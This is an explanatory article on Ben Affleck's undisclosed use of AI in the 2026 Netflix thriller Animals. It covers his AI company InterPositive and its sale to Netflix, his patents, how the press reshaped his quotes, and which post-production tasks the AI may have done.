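# Ben Affleck's Undisclosed AI Use in the Netflix Film Animals

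## What is Animals, and how is Affleck connected to Netflix's AI tools?

*Animals* is a 2026 American crime thriller about a kidnapping during a Los Angeles mayoral race. Ben Affleck directed, co-wrote and co-produced the film, and plays the lead. Netflix released it on its streaming service on 9 October 2026. The Week's *‘Animals’* (2026) had reported in August that it would also open in select cinemas that day. Nine days before the release, Affleck said on stage that he had used artificial intelligence for "lots of things" in the film and was hesitant to point them out, as GamesRadar+ reported in *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"*.

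Affleck founded a company that makes AI tools for filmmakers. Netflix bought it seven months before *Animals* came out, and he became an adviser to Netflix as part of the deal.

### The film

Affleck plays Mark Kimball, an independent candidate trailing in the race, and Kerry Washington plays his wife Abigail. On Halloween an anonymous caller threatens to kill their son unless they pay $7 million by midnight. The Kimballs can't raise the money, because Mark has secretly borrowed against an inheritance to fund his campaign. The kidnappers turn out to have grabbed the wrong boy. Gillian Anderson, Steven Yeun, Adriana Paz, Luis Gerardo Méndez and Ray Fisher are also in the cast.

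Connor O. McIntyre and Billy Ray wrote the script with Affleck. Robert Elswit shot the film, William Goldenberg and Christopher Rouse edited it, and Harry Gregson-Williams wrote the music. Netflix Tudum's *In Animals, Ben Affleck and Kerry Washington Face a Mysterious Threat* (2026) lists Matt Damon, Dani Bernfeld, Brad Weston and Collin Creighton as Affleck's fellow producers. Netflix made the film with Artists Equity, a studio Affleck and Damon founded with Gerry Cardinale of the investment firm RedBird Capital.

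*Animals* is Affleck's sixth feature as a director. Netflix first announced it with Damon as the star, and Affleck wanted Jennifer Garner to play the wife, but he then put the project on hold. In *Ben Affleck on ‘Radically’ Reworking ‘Animals’* (Chitwood, 2026), he describes a "devastating" phone call about a Spike Lee and Denzel Washington film with a similar plot. *Ben Affleck’s Upcoming Netflix Crime Thriller ‘Animals’* (What's on Netflix, 2026) attributes the delay to a clash with another Affleck film, *The Accountant 2*. Both could be true. The project came back in February 2025 with Affleck in Damon's role, and shooting began in Los Angeles on 7 March. *Ben Affleck Filming Pivotal Scene for New Netflix Movie ‘Animals’* (Moore, 2025) gave 16 April as the last day of shooting and included pictures from the city's storm drains, where the crew had been filming gunfire and chases.

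### Some film and AI terms

Post-production is the editing, visual effects, colour and sound work done on a film after shooting. It starts from the dailies, the raw footage from each day's shooting.

Visual effects, or VFX, are images that someone adds or alters after the shoot. Many are changes that viewers are not meant to notice. For example, when a performer jumps off a roof while hanging from a safety cable, the camera records the cable. An artist later removes it from every frame and fills in the sky or brick behind it. Film crews did this long before they had AI, and hardly anyone would call it cheating. Wire removal was also the first example Affleck gave when he described his company's tools in a Netflix video, which Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) quotes.

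Generative AI is software trained on examples to produce new images, video, sound or text. Hollywood is most afraid of text-to-video, which turns a typed description into a finished clip. The Ankler's *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?* distinguishes text-to-video systems from two other things also called AI: production tools that clean up effects or adjust lighting, and digital doubles that put an actor's face or voice on screen without the actor being there.

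That division is useful, though the line between the first two is blurry. To fill in the brick behind a stunt wire, an artist working by hand or a generative model has to create part of the picture that the camera never recorded. Affleck has stressed that his company's software is not for making films out of nothing, while Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says Netflix bought the company to give its creators more "GenAI tools". These descriptions are compatible because software can be generative without being text-to-video. A director who admits to using AI might mean anything from patching a wall to inventing a performance.

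### InterPositive

Affleck founded his company, InterPositive, in 2022. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, he says he did so after watching early AI models fall short of what film sets need. He hired a small team of engineers, researchers and creatives, and they shot their own training footage on a soundstage. The resulting tools fix or alter footage that a crew has already shot. A filmmaker supplies the dailies and gets an AI model adapted to that one film.

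The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026) reports that Affleck incorporated the business as Fin Bone LLC and never mentioned it publicly in four years. He often spoke about AI during that time. At a CNBC conference in 2024, he said that AI could not write Shakespeare and that its proper role was as a craftsman. The audience had no way of knowing that he owned an AI company. He also signed on to the Creators Coalition on AI, a group of Hollywood figures formed in late 2025 to promote responsible use of the technology.

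Affleck's work on AI was not completely secret. When TheWrap made enquiries in March 2026, one person who works with AI startups had never heard of InterPositive and had asked many others without finding anyone who had, but two people in the field knew that Affleck was working on something. The US Patent Office had also granted InterPositive a patent in December 2025 that named "Benjamin Geza Affleck-Boldt" as the inventor. It covers teaching an AI model to recognise how a shot was filmed, including the lens and camera movement. Follows (2026) went through all 68 pages of the patent in *What does the patent behind Netflix's acquisition of Ben Affleck's AI company*. Moneywise dates an application by Affleck to November 2024 but gives a different title, so there may be two patents.

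Netflix announced the purchase on 5 March 2026. Talks began the previous autumn, when Affleck approached Netflix executives, according to The Next Web. The whole team of 16 moved to Netflix, and Affleck became a senior adviser. Netflix said it would offer the tools to the filmmakers it works with and had no plans to sell them to anyone else. Around the same time, Artists Equity signed a multi-year deal giving Netflix first refusal on its future streaming projects.

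By the spring of 2026, Affleck was directing a film for Netflix, his studio had a long-term deal with the company, and he was advising it on tools he had invented. RedBird was also connected to both of his businesses. Moneywise names it as InterPositive's original backer, and its founder co-founded Artists Equity. None of this is improper, and Netflix itself made the adviser role public, but these ties mean that when Affleck talks about AI in film, he has a professional interest in people being comfortable with it.

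### What Netflix paid

Netflix gave no price for InterPositive in March. Six days after the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI* (2026) reported a price of up to $600 million, citing people familiar with the matter. They said the cash price was lower and that InterPositive's owners would earn more if the company met certain performance targets.

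The more precise figure of $587 million comes from Netflix, though linking it to InterPositive takes one step of inference. In the acquisitions note of its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the US securities regulator on 17 April, Netflix states that it completed a purchase in March 2026 for approximately $587 million in cash. It doesn't name the company it bought. That company was almost certainly InterPositive, because Netflix told shareholders that it had acquired InterPositive in that quarter, the note lists no other completed purchase, and Bloomberg's sources had already given a similar price.

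The $587 million figure is probably the cash price, and "up to $600 million" the maximum if InterPositive hits its targets. The owners would then still have roughly $13 million to earn.

The accounts give some support to this. Netflix's cash flow statement for the quarter shows that it spent $585.7 million on acquisitions, so it had already paid nearly all of the $587 million by the end of March. That leaves little room in the $587 million for bonuses that depend on later results. The missing million or so is probably cash that InterPositive had in the bank, which companies normally subtract. Still, the $13 million is a rough estimate. The $600 million figure came from anonymous sources and appears to be rounded, and the acquisitions note doesn't mention performance payments.

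The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (2026) and TechRadar brought the number to a wider public in July. "Payday" is a bit misleading if readers take it to mean Affleck's own. The $587 million is the price of the whole company, which had at least one outside backer, and Netflix's note doesn't show how the money was divided.

The price works out to about $37 million for each of the company's 16 employees. Bloomberg called the deal one of Netflix's biggest purchases ever. Netflix could afford it, having collected a $2.8 billion fee that same quarter when its planned merger with Warner Bros. Discovery fell through.

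### Did Affleck make the film before or after the sale?

The table sets the history of the film beside that of the company.

| Date | *Animals* | InterPositive |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | Affleck founds the company |
| January 2024 | First announcement, with Damon to star | |
| November 2024 | | Affleck files a patent application |
| February 2025 | The project restarts with Affleck in the lead | |
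| 7 March to 16 April 2025 | Shooting in Los Angeles | |
| Autumn 2025 | | Affleck approaches Netflix |
| December 2025 | | The US Patent Office grants InterPositive a patent |
| January 2026 | A listings site has the film in post-production | |
| 5 March 2026 | | Netflix announces the purchase, and Affleck becomes senior adviser |
| 17 April 2026 | | Netflix reports a $587 million acquisition |
| Late July 2026 | The running time is public | |
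| August 2026 | Affleck releases the trailer | |
| 30 September 2026 | Affleck says that he used AI in the film | |
| 9 October 2026 | Release on Netflix and in select cinemas | |

Filming on Animals ended months before Affleck approached Netflix about selling InterPositive, and more than ten months before the sale. During the shoot, InterPositive was still his own private company, and it was secret.

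Post-production is harder to date, and it matters more because InterPositive designed its tools for that stage. Editors often start during the shoot, so the work on *Animals* almost certainly began in the spring of 2025. Its end date is unclear. Movie Insider's *Animals Movie*, a listings page and a weak source, has the film entering post-production in January 2026, but that date probably reflects when someone updated the page. By late July, What's on Netflix had listed a running time of 108 minutes, so the cut was presumably final or close to it. The sale falls within this window of more than a year, so Affleck may have finished the film before 5 March 2026 or worked on it for months afterwards.

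The timing somewhat affects how his use of AI looks. If he ran InterPositive's software on *Animals* before March 2026, he was trying out his own startup's product on a film for Netflix, possibly while negotiating to sell Netflix the startup. If he ran it afterwards, he was using Netflix's in-house tools while advising the company.

Neither of those conditions is confirmed. InterPositive is older than *Animals*, so Affleck had access to its technology the whole time the film was being made. That doesn't show that he used it on the film, and other companies also make AI tools for post-production. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, told TheWrap in March that InterPositive's software was not yet "a fully complete and ready to go tool for every production". That is weak evidence against its use on *Animals*, because a founder who directs films is about the most likely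 person to try a tool before it is ready for everyone else.

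## What did Affleck say about the AI, and what did he leave out?

Most of what Affleck is known to have said about the AI in *Animals* comes from one short answer. He confirmed that he had used AI and named the stage of production where it helped most, but he did not say specifically how he used it. The words "ethical" and "simple" in the headlines that followed came from elsewhere.

### The answer at Screentime

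Bloomberg journalist Lucas Shaw interviewed Affleck at Screentime, Bloomberg's annual conference on the entertainment business, on the evening of Wednesday 30 September 2026, the night before the film's Los Angeles premiere. *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition* (Cheng, 2026), which TheWrap had online by 9:03 that night, led with Affleck's response to Damon rather than with the AI. Damon had claimed in January that Netflix urged the two of them to restate a film's plot several times for distracted viewers. Affleck ridiculed the idea and said that Netflix had given him no notes on *Animals*. Most reports about the AI followed on 1 October.

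Affleck discussed the role of AI in the film only when asked about it, according to Fore (2026) in *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*. The trade site Deadline transcribed the fullest version of his answer, which Celebitchy's *Ben Affleck used AI ‘for lots of things’ in ‘Animals’* (2026) reprints.

Affleck started by admitting that he had used AI "for lots of things in that movie". He said he was "hesitant to point out what they are or even talk about it" because people in his business are trying to create an illusion of reality. He compared it to a magician telling the audience before a show that "there's another bunny under here" and that one of the spectators is "a plant", which he said "sort of ruins it".

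Affleck then returned to the film. "But yes, we did use it," he said, calling *Animals* a good example "because it's a very human movie" that isn't set in space and "doesn't have visual effects". He said AI still let the crew move faster in some cases, "really mostly in post-production", and "do things that otherwise we wouldn't have been able to do".

That last sentence is the most informative part of the answer, but several outlets left it out, including GamesRadar+ and The A.V. Club in *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026).

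"Mostly" implies that he also used some AI outside post-production, perhaps in planning the film or on set. He mentioned two benefits, saving time and doing things the crew otherwise couldn't. If AI had only saved time, the crew could have made the same film without it and finished later. But if AI let them do things they otherwise couldn't, some of what viewers see or hear is there because of AI. Affleck didn't explain whether that work would have been technically impossible without AI or just too slow and expensive. The second is more likely, since effects artists can produce nearly any image given enough time and money.

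The remark about visual effects is confusing. If a crew uses AI to alter a picture in post-production, the result is a visual effect, even if nobody notices it. The remark could be literally true if the AI was used only on the sound or the editing. More likely, Affleck meant that the film has no obvious effects such as spaceships or monsters. In a separate interview with The Hollywood Reporter that week, he said that AI fails if the audience can see it, "just like a bad visual effect", so he evidently thinks of AI and visual effects as similar.

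At Screentime, Affleck made a general disclosure, telling viewers that the film uses AI but not where. He was reluctant to make an itemised disclosure, which would identify the shots, sounds or tasks involved. His comparison to a magician giving away particular tricks is a reason for keeping those details private. It isn't much of a reason for hiding that he used AI at all, and he didn't hide it.

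Affleck also said that once filmmakers get "a sense of control" over AI, they stop seeing it as alien and frightening. He called it "another form of computing" and placed it in a long series of technical improvements in film and television. He also insisted that nobody will be able to type in a prompt and get a film people want to see.

Film-News.co.uk's *Ben Affleck defends using AI in new movie Animals* presents the computing remark as his defence of what he did in *Animals*, but in the quotations he is talking about the technology in general. The remark also reveals little about the film, because "computing" covers both software that removes a stunt wire and software that generates a whole scene.

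### Where "ethical" comes from

The A.V. Club put "ethical" in quotation marks in its headline, as though Affleck had used the word. In the remarks it quotes, the idea appears only in the bracketed words "[of how to use AI ethically]", inserted between "a good example" and "because it's a very human movie". The A.V. Club credits The Hollywood Reporter for its account of the talk, so the insertion probably started there. Film-News.co.uk printed it too. GamesRadar+ dropped the brackets and reported, as Affleck's own opinion, that the film was a "good example" of using AI ethically. Deadline's version of the sentence doesn't mention ethics.

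Journalists often add words in brackets to make a spoken quote clear in print. The "AI" in "I used AI for lots of things" is also an addition, and it is clearly correct. The addition about ethics is riskier because it determines what *Animals* is supposed to be an example of.

The Hollywood Reporter may have had a good reason for it. If Shaw had just asked about using AI ethically, readers would need those words to follow the answer. But neither The A.V. Club nor GamesRadar+ quotes Shaw's question, and the rest of Affleck's answer fits a different reading better. He said that the film is very human, isn't in space and has no visual effects, but that AI helped anyway. That sounds like a point about usefulness. He seems to have meant that AI, which people expect in a science fiction epic, had also helped with a story about a couple trying to save their son.

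The word "ethical" does refer to *Animals*, but it is probably a journalist's. Affleck might well accept it, since the rules on training data and consent he described to The Hollywood Reporter are plainly ethical. It is reasonable to ask whether the film follows those rules, but less reasonable to quote the word as his.

The A.V. Club also tried to work out what Affleck's ethics were, quoting a statement he wrote about InterPositive in March, when Netflix bought the company. He wrote that the team had deliberately used small datasets, built models around "filmmaking techniques" rather than performances, and added restraints to keep creative decisions with artists. The A.V. Club said he had "apparently" followed this credo on *Animals*. He may have, but the statement describes a product, and he wrote it almost seven months before he publicly discussed AI in the film.

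### Where "simple" comes from

Affleck used the word "simple" in the separate interview with The Hollywood Reporter to describe how he decides which AI to use. Film-News.co.uk's *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI* says he has a "really simple" approach to the technology, but it quotes only those two words, not the full sentence. His rule is that he wouldn't use anything that trains on copyrighted work, or on the work of his peers or people he admires. "That was why we created a dataset that was proprietary," he said, so that it "wouldn't have to be extractive".

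The article and AsiaOne's *Ben Affleck explains his 'really simple' approach to using AI* (2026), published on 3 October, both introduce this as his plan for using AI in future. He was therefore calling his general approach to AI simple. Nothing in the quotations shows him describing the AI work in *Animals* as simple or minor, though someone who saw only the headlines might think he had.

Elsewhere in the interview, Affleck said he has no interest in films "where you just type things and things come out" and doubts that audiences will ever care enough to watch one. He wants the technology in the hands of companies that have agreements with Hollywood's unions and won't put people in a film without their permission or without paying them. He said many tech platforms don't meet that standard. He argued that if Hollywood rejects AI altogether, others will take it over and the film business will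 be weaker.

He also said that Netflix asks filmmakers whether they want to try the tools. He called them "a discrete set of tools" and "another interesting post [post-production] tool", and said they are "not about making fake people or replacing anybody, ever".

If all of this applies to *Animals*, the film contains no invented performers and its AI work consisted of separate, limited jobs, which would fit with "mostly in post-production". But Affleck was describing a set of tools that he helped create and now advises Netflix on. He didn't say that he used only those tools on *Animals*, or that every use of AI in the film followed the same rules.

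Affleck says in the interview that Netflix offers AI tools but leaves the decision to use them to the filmmaker, and that it gave him no notes on *Animals*. If his account is right, the choice to use AI was most likely his own.

### Did he say more by release day?

Affleck had probably disclosed at least one use of AI in *Animals* by the day it came out, 9 October. TheWrap interviewed him a few days earlier and published the conversation that day. The introduction to Chitwood's article lists "what he used AI for in his kidnapping thriller" among the subjects they discussed. Whatever he disclosed doesn't seem to have spread as widely as his initial hesitation.

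This makes Affleck's description of himself at Screentime as only "a little bit" hesitant look fairly accurate. Some coverage made him sound firmer. Film-News.co.uk's *Ben Affleck reveals he used AI in new movie Animals* reported that he did not want to reveal where the AI was. That was a fair description of his position on the evening of 30 September, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a permanent refusal.

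Zach Baron also asked him about the sale of InterPositive on GQ's podcast *One More Question*. Affleck gave a long, roundabout answer, which Europa Press' *Ben Affleck se revela como un entusiasta y experto en inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises in Spanish. He said he had liked computers since he was young and had learned to program in Python, though not very well. His fame got him into companies such as Google and OpenAI, where he talked to engineers about their work. Generative AI frightened him until he decided that the people building it had no experience of making films.

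The most useful part of Affleck's answer is his account of how he trained his own models. He spent about eight months shooting footage with many cameras, then used it for the last stage of training open models for specific tasks. Open models are AI models that anyone can download and adapt, and their developers have already trained them on a large amount of other material.

These models therefore can't have learned only from his own footage. That seems to conflict with his rule against using anything trained on copyrighted work, unless the original developers had permission for everything they used. Europa Press's summary doesn't identify the open models, so it doesn't settle whether the developers had that permission.

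The summary contains no examples of AI in *Animals*. Affleck mentioned in passing that the reported price of InterPositive was wrong and that he hadn't been its only owner, but he didn't give the correct price.

### His "propaganda" remark

At Screentime, Affleck also dismissed some of the larger fears about AI as "propaganda". Fore quotes him listing the fears that "It's going to kill us all, we're paperclips" and that AI will wipe out half of all white-collar jobs. The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into them. He made a similar point to GQ, and Celebitchy's *Ben Affleck* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying that AI isn't going "to turn on Skynet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. "Propaganda" is an unfair word for worries that many AI researchers sincerely hold.

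Affleck said that films using AI employ as many people as before, or more. Fore compared this claim with US Labor Department figures showing that the film and video industry lost 49,000 jobs, or 21%, between 2016 and 2026. Those figures don't disprove his claim, because they cover the whole industry and much of the decade came before AI could do useful work on films. But he gave no numbers of his own. He does worry about other effects of AI, including grade inflation at colleges and "learned helplessness".

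### What reporters added

Affleck doesn't name any tool in the quotations that Deadline and The A.V. Club printed, but both made assumptions about the software. Deadline wrote that he was showing off the technology he had sold to Netflix, and The A.V. Club thought it obvious that he would use InterPositive's tools in his own Netflix film.

Affleck may well have used his own company's software on *Animals*. He says that he avoids AI trained on copyrighted work and that he built his own dataset for that reason, so the software was the natural choice if he followed that rule on the film. But other companies also sell AI models that they say they trained on licensed material, and a film crew may use several products. The A.V. Club called what he used a "generative tool", but Affleck didn't specify in his quoted answer what kind of AI it was.

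The table separates Affleck's statements about *Animals* from what reporters added. The last column lists what his quoted remarks leave out, though he may have named some of the tasks in his interview with TheWrap.

| Subject | What Affleck stated | What reporters inferred | Missing from his quoted remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether he used AI | He did, for "lots of things" | The AI was generative (The A.V. Club) | The number and type of uses |
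| Stage of production | "Mostly in post-production" | | Which shots, sounds or tasks, and what he used AI for at other stages |
| Benefit | Faster work in some cases, and results the crew couldn't otherwise have achieved | | What those results were |
| Software | | It came from InterPositive (Deadline and The A.V. Club) | The names of any tools or vendors |
| Ethics | *Animals* was "a good example" and "a very human movie" | It was an example of using AI ethically (GamesRadar+) | Which models he used on the film, and what their developers trained them on |
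| Amount of AI in the film | | | Any share of the 108-minute running time |

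## What could the AI have done in the film?

Affleck did not say at Screentime that he had used InterPositive's tools on *Animals*, and Netflix did not mention the film when it announced in March that it was buying the company. Journalists made the connection, in Deadline, The A.V. Club and Фильм Про's *Бен Аффлек использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*. The Фильм Про piece, a Russian news item, presents the thriller as Affleck's demonstration of what Netflix got for its $587 million.

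They are probably right, but they are reasoning from Affleck's history rather than from information about the production. The end credits would be better evidence, as would a statement from an editor, the cinematographer or a visual effects supervisor. A credit for InterPositive would show that the crew used its tools, though not where. A credit for Eyeline, Netflix's in-house effects and research arm, would be harder to interpret, because TheWrap reported in March that Netflix was merging InterPositive into Eyeline. Affleck may also have named the software in his interview with Chitwood, which covers what he used AI for.

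A later article, The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means*, reports that by March Netflix had already begun using the technology to generate scenes for some of its own productions. If so, the tools were usable while *Animals* may still have been in post-production. But the article doesn't name the productions, and its writer may have been thinking of Netflix's other AI work. Moltenbrey points out in *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep’s clothing?* that Netflix had already drawn attention for an AI effects scene in its series *El Eternauta*.

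### From the soundstage to the finished shot

In InterPositive's method, the company trains a general model, a filmmaker adapts it to one film, and the adapted model then changes particular shots.

The general model was trained partly on footage that Affleck's team shot for it on a soundstage. In March, TheWrap questioned whether such a small company could have built a powerful enough model, given the billions of dollars that Google and OpenAI spend on training. Affleck later told GQ that he started from open models, which largely answers the question, because their developers had already done the expensive work of getting a computer to produce believable video.

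A soundstage is useful because the crew controls everything on it. On a real street the sun moves, traffic passes and the actors do something slightly different each time, so it is hard to tell what caused a particular change in the picture. On a soundstage, a crew can repeat the same action and change only the lens or one lamp. One of Affleck's pending patent applications covers training of this kind. The method systematically varies filmmaking settings so that the model learns how each one affects the result, according to the patent examiner's report reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data* (2026).

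Next, the filmmaker supplies the dailies, and further training on them produces what TheWrap calls a "mini-model" for that film. Dailies contain far more footage than the finished film because they include every take of every shot, from all the angles the crew tried, with the actors in costume on the real sets. A model trained on them has plenty of examples of how a particular set, such as a kitchen, looks in the film's lighting, which a general model lacks.

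Moltenbrey explains that a filmmaker has to shoot the movie before building a model around it. Affleck said he used AI "mostly in post-production," so he may also have used it to plan *Animals* before shooting. If he did, he must have used something other than a production-specific model.

Finally, the filmmaker picks a shot and asks for a change. The details of this step are unclear because InterPositive hasn't published a manual. The pending application includes an interface where users describe the video they want in "metadata language", presumably terms such as lens, camera angle and lighting, since Affleck says he wanted the tools to match the vocabulary cinematographers already use. The system produces a new version of the shot, which an editor can keep or discard. Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) adds that the software "learns as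 it goes".

A text-to-video model generates the people, the room and the light from patterns in its training data, because it has no dailies to work from. TheWrap cites ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which people have used to create fights between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. No Film School's *Ben Affleck's $600M Bet on AI* contrasts InterPositive with Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video system. OpenAI has since closed Sora, and the last part went offline on 24 September 2026, according to Fora Soft, six days before Affleck spoke at Screentime.

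### The patents

Affleck has at least four US patents on this work. *10 Things to Know About Ben Affleck's AI Patent Filings*, a blog post from the video production company Beverly Boy, lists 14 filings worldwide, including three granted US patents. The examiner's report on the pending application compares that application with a fourth patent of Affleck's that the post missed, US Patent 12,322,036.

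The patent that Follows read describes a "captioner", a model that labels a clip with a description of how the crew filmed it. The captioner estimates the focal length of the lens, how the camera moved, how much of the picture is in focus and the angle of view. Most vision software identifies the contents of a picture, such as a dog or a man driving a car. The captioner also detects which objects block others and how much faster near objects shift than distant ones when the camera moves, both of which are clues to depth.

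Labels like these would be useful for training a model that generates video. If thousands of clips are labeled "long lens, slow push in", the model can learn what that kind of shot looks like, and a director can then ask for one. Follows thinks few filmmakers would object to software that accurately describes footage. He's right about the captioner, but the parts of the system that change pictures are more contentious.

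Patent 12,322,036 describes a method for training a model on depth as well as video. A Lidar scanner maps a set in three dimensions by bouncing laser light off it and measuring the distance to each surface. The method matches that map to ordinary flat video, adds records of the camera settings, composition and lighting, and trains a model on the combination. Depth matters for several of the advertised jobs. If a director wants a lamp on the left of a room instead of the right, for example, the position of a chair's shadow depends on how far the chair stands from the wall, and a single flat image doesn't reliably show that distance.

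In the same patent, the company describes the technology's purpose as improving the "realism and quality of generated video content". This is an outright statement that the technology generates video, whereas promotional descriptions of InterPositive tend to focus on fixing and enhancing footage.

The pending application, which Affleck filed in November 2024, adds synthetic data, or computer-generated training examples. Software can in principle use a three-dimensional map of a set to work out how the set would look from positions where there was no camera. The method trains models on these artificial views and on real dailies with written labels.

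The examiner rejected this application in January 2026, and in April Netflix, its new owner, asked for further examination. The examiner considered the idea obvious but did not object that it wouldn't work. Its main elements had appeared in earlier publications, including one that describes how visual effects crews already record lens and lighting details on set and scan the scenery with Lidar. A well-organised effects department was therefore already collecting much of the information that InterPositive wants.

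The method in InterPositive's patent application includes updating the models with feedback "generated during actual film production operations". Affleck, the company's owner, began directing *Animals* a few months after the filing. But inventors can patent methods they have never used, so the application doesn't show that he used this one on the film.

The filings also cover more than Netflix advertises. The Beverly Boy blog reports that they propose using AI for extras, aerial photography, close-up inserts of objects, and reshoots, and that they describe a phone app that would make home videos look like a "Classic 70's mob movie". The blog is a weak source, but The A.V. Club also reports that the 2024 application promised savings on background actors, set dressing and effects. A film can only save much on extras by generating people to replace them or by copying the ones it has. That is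 hard to reconcile with Affleck's recent statement that Netflix's tools are "not about making fake people". His plans may have changed since 2024, or he may not count indistinct background figures as fake people.

### The advertised jobs

In Netflix's video, which Michigan Public (2026) quotes, Affleck says a filmmaker can use a production-specific model to remove wires, reframe a shot, "get a shot you missed", shape the lighting and enhance backgrounds. The Ankler adds fixing continuity, so that details match from one shot to the next.

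These jobs differ enormously in how much of the picture the software has to create.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | How crews did it before | What is newly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing wires | A stunt with the cable visible | The same stunt without the cable | Artists painted over the cable frame by frame | A thin strip of background |
| Relighting | A shot with the wrong light | The same action in different light | Colour correction, or filming again | Highlights and shadows |
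| Reframing | A shot with the wrong composition | A closer, wider or shifted view | Cropping, or building extra scenery digitally | Fine detail in a crop, the edges of a wider view, or most of the picture for a new angle |
| Replacing backgrounds | Actors in front of one place | The same actors in front of another | Green screens, or cutting out the actors by hand | Potentially everything behind the actors |
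| Fixing continuity | Two takes that don't match | Two takes that do | Choosing another take, painting or reshooting | The object and the patch it used to cover |
| Supplying a missing shot | The dailies | A shot nobody filmed | Reshooting, or borrowing a shot from elsewhere | The whole picture |

Wire removal is the smallest job. A cable six pixels wide, running from top to bottom of a frame 3,840 pixels across, covers about 0.16% of the picture. The artist or the software often has to invent less than that, because the cable moves with the actor and a neighbouring frame shows the wall behind it.

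Small changes aren't always easy, though. Govaere, who writes a newsletter, lists crafts including "roto" (tracing the outline of a person or object through a shot), "matchmove" (working out how the camera moved so that added objects stay in place) and compositing (combining the layers into one image). He argues that these look routine from above but feel like "judgment under pressure" to the people doing them. No Film School gives the example of a coffee cup that moved between takes. To put the cup back, someone has to fill in the table where it stood, match its shadow to the lamp, and make the actor's sleeve pass in front of it at the right moment.

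Relighting differs from colour correction, which Bloomberg Law lists among InterPositive's uses. Colour correction can make a whole shot warmer or darker by changing the values the camera recorded, without adding anything to the scene. Relighting can change the direction of the light, which requires working out where new shadows would fall. *Bringing Digital Light to Live-Action Filmmaking* (Bhattacharyya, 2025) describes research by Andrew Gordon and Natali Chavez at the University of Southern California on doing this with AI. Its example is a heroine facing a fire-breathing dragon, whose breath has to light up her face, sword and armour. With AI relighting, a director on a small budget can add that light after the shoot instead of filming the scene again.

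Reframing covers the widest range of changes. If an editor crops a shot to make it closer, the software only has to sharpen what is left. If the editor widens the shot, the software must create whatever was just outside the frame. Showing the scene from the other side of a table would require it to generate most of the picture, including the hidden side of somebody's face.

Many of the missing shots that editors want contain no actors, such as a phone lighting up or the outside of a house at dusk. A second crew often films these "inserts" and "establishing shots" without the main cast. Generating one with AI is a bigger technical step than removing a wire, but it doesn't alter anyone's performance. Generating a missing close-up of the lead actor would mean creating part of a performance.

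### An invented example

In a hypothetical film, Anna tells her brother Tom that she has sold their parents' house. The crew filmed Anna in close-up, Tom in close-up for the first half of the conversation, and both of them in a wide shot. Then they lost the location. In the editing room, the director discovers that Anna's face suddenly turns grey in her best take because a cloud passed over, and that there is no close-up of Tom hearing the news.

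The director asks the software to fix Anna's light in a four-second shot, which is 96 frames at the usual 24 frames a second. The software processes all 96. Anna's cheek is now brighter and a soft shadow falls beside her nose, but her words, her pauses and the look in her eyes are the same. If the software works properly, the actress would recognise everything she did.

Now the director asks for a two-second close-up of Tom that was never filmed, so the software has to generate all 48 frames without matching originals. It has plenty of footage of Tom's face, his jumper and the wall behind him, so the picture may look perfect. But it also has to give him an expression, such as hurt or secret relief. The actor made that choice in the wide shot, where his face is tiny, but never in close-up. In the new shot, the software generates an expression and the director approves it.

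The director could instead enlarge Tom's face from the wide shot, which is cheaper and uses the actor's real work. If the crop is a quarter of the original frame's width and height, only one pixel in 16 of the enlarged picture comes directly from the camera, and software calculates the rest. The reaction is still the actor's own even though most of the pixels are new, so the share of new pixels is a poor measure of how much AI has changed a film.

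Or the editor could take a close-up of Tom listening from earlier in the conversation and put it after Anna's news. Editors have misled viewers this way for about as long as film editing has existed, and audiences readily see grief in the face of a man who was listening to small talk. Unlike with an AI-generated expression, though, the actor did make this one at some point.

Relighting Anna and generating Tom both count as using AI in post-production. Either could save a day of reshooting, and either would let the director do something she otherwise couldn't. If she later told an audience that AI had helped "mostly in post-production", nobody could tell which of the two she meant.

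Affleck has given reasons to think that InterPositive's tools could make Tom's close-up and reasons to think that they couldn't. TheWrap quotes him saying that the technology is "not a way of imposing a new set of reactions" on a character, which agrees with his March statement about InterPositive. Taken at face value, that rules out generating Tom's reaction. But he also said that the tool is "trained on the character that the actor has already built", and he advertises its ability to supply missed shots. A system that has learned a character's face from the dailies sounds technically capable of producing another two seconds of it. The limit he describes may be built into the software, or it may just be his view of how people should use it.

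### Which uses fit what Affleck said?

Small repairs to existing footage are the most likely use. They fit Affleck's remarks about working faster, mostly in post-production, and his view that AI fails if the audience can see it. Scenes like the storm-drain chases often leave safety equipment in the picture, which AI could remove. Shooting also took almost six weeks, so the editors had to join shots from different days into what looks like a single Halloween evening, and relighting and continuity fixes could help those shots match.

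Affleck probably also used AI for something more ambitious than wire removal. His remark about doing things that were otherwise out of reach makes more sense if he used it to change the direction of light, reframe a shot or replace a background. This inference is only moderately strong, since AI may just have made many ordinary fixes affordable.

The film could also have used AI on its sound, which wouldn't require InterPositive. Фильм Про mentions AI that removes wind machine noise from recordings, and software that automatically traces outlines and tracks faces so that artists can make actors look younger. Tools like these are now a normal part of post-production, so "lots of things" might include a dozen of them.

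Affleck's statements don't rule out AI-generated inserts, distant crowds or set extensions. Bigger crowds would be an obvious use in a film about a mayoral race. There is no direct evidence that AI was used for any of these in *Animals*, and generated crowds would be the hardest to reconcile with his remark about fake people.

Affleck's statements rule out very little. His answer excludes a film that used AI only for planning, and the weeks of shooting with a full cast exclude one generated entirely from text prompts. His remark that the film has no visual effects probably excludes only obvious ones.

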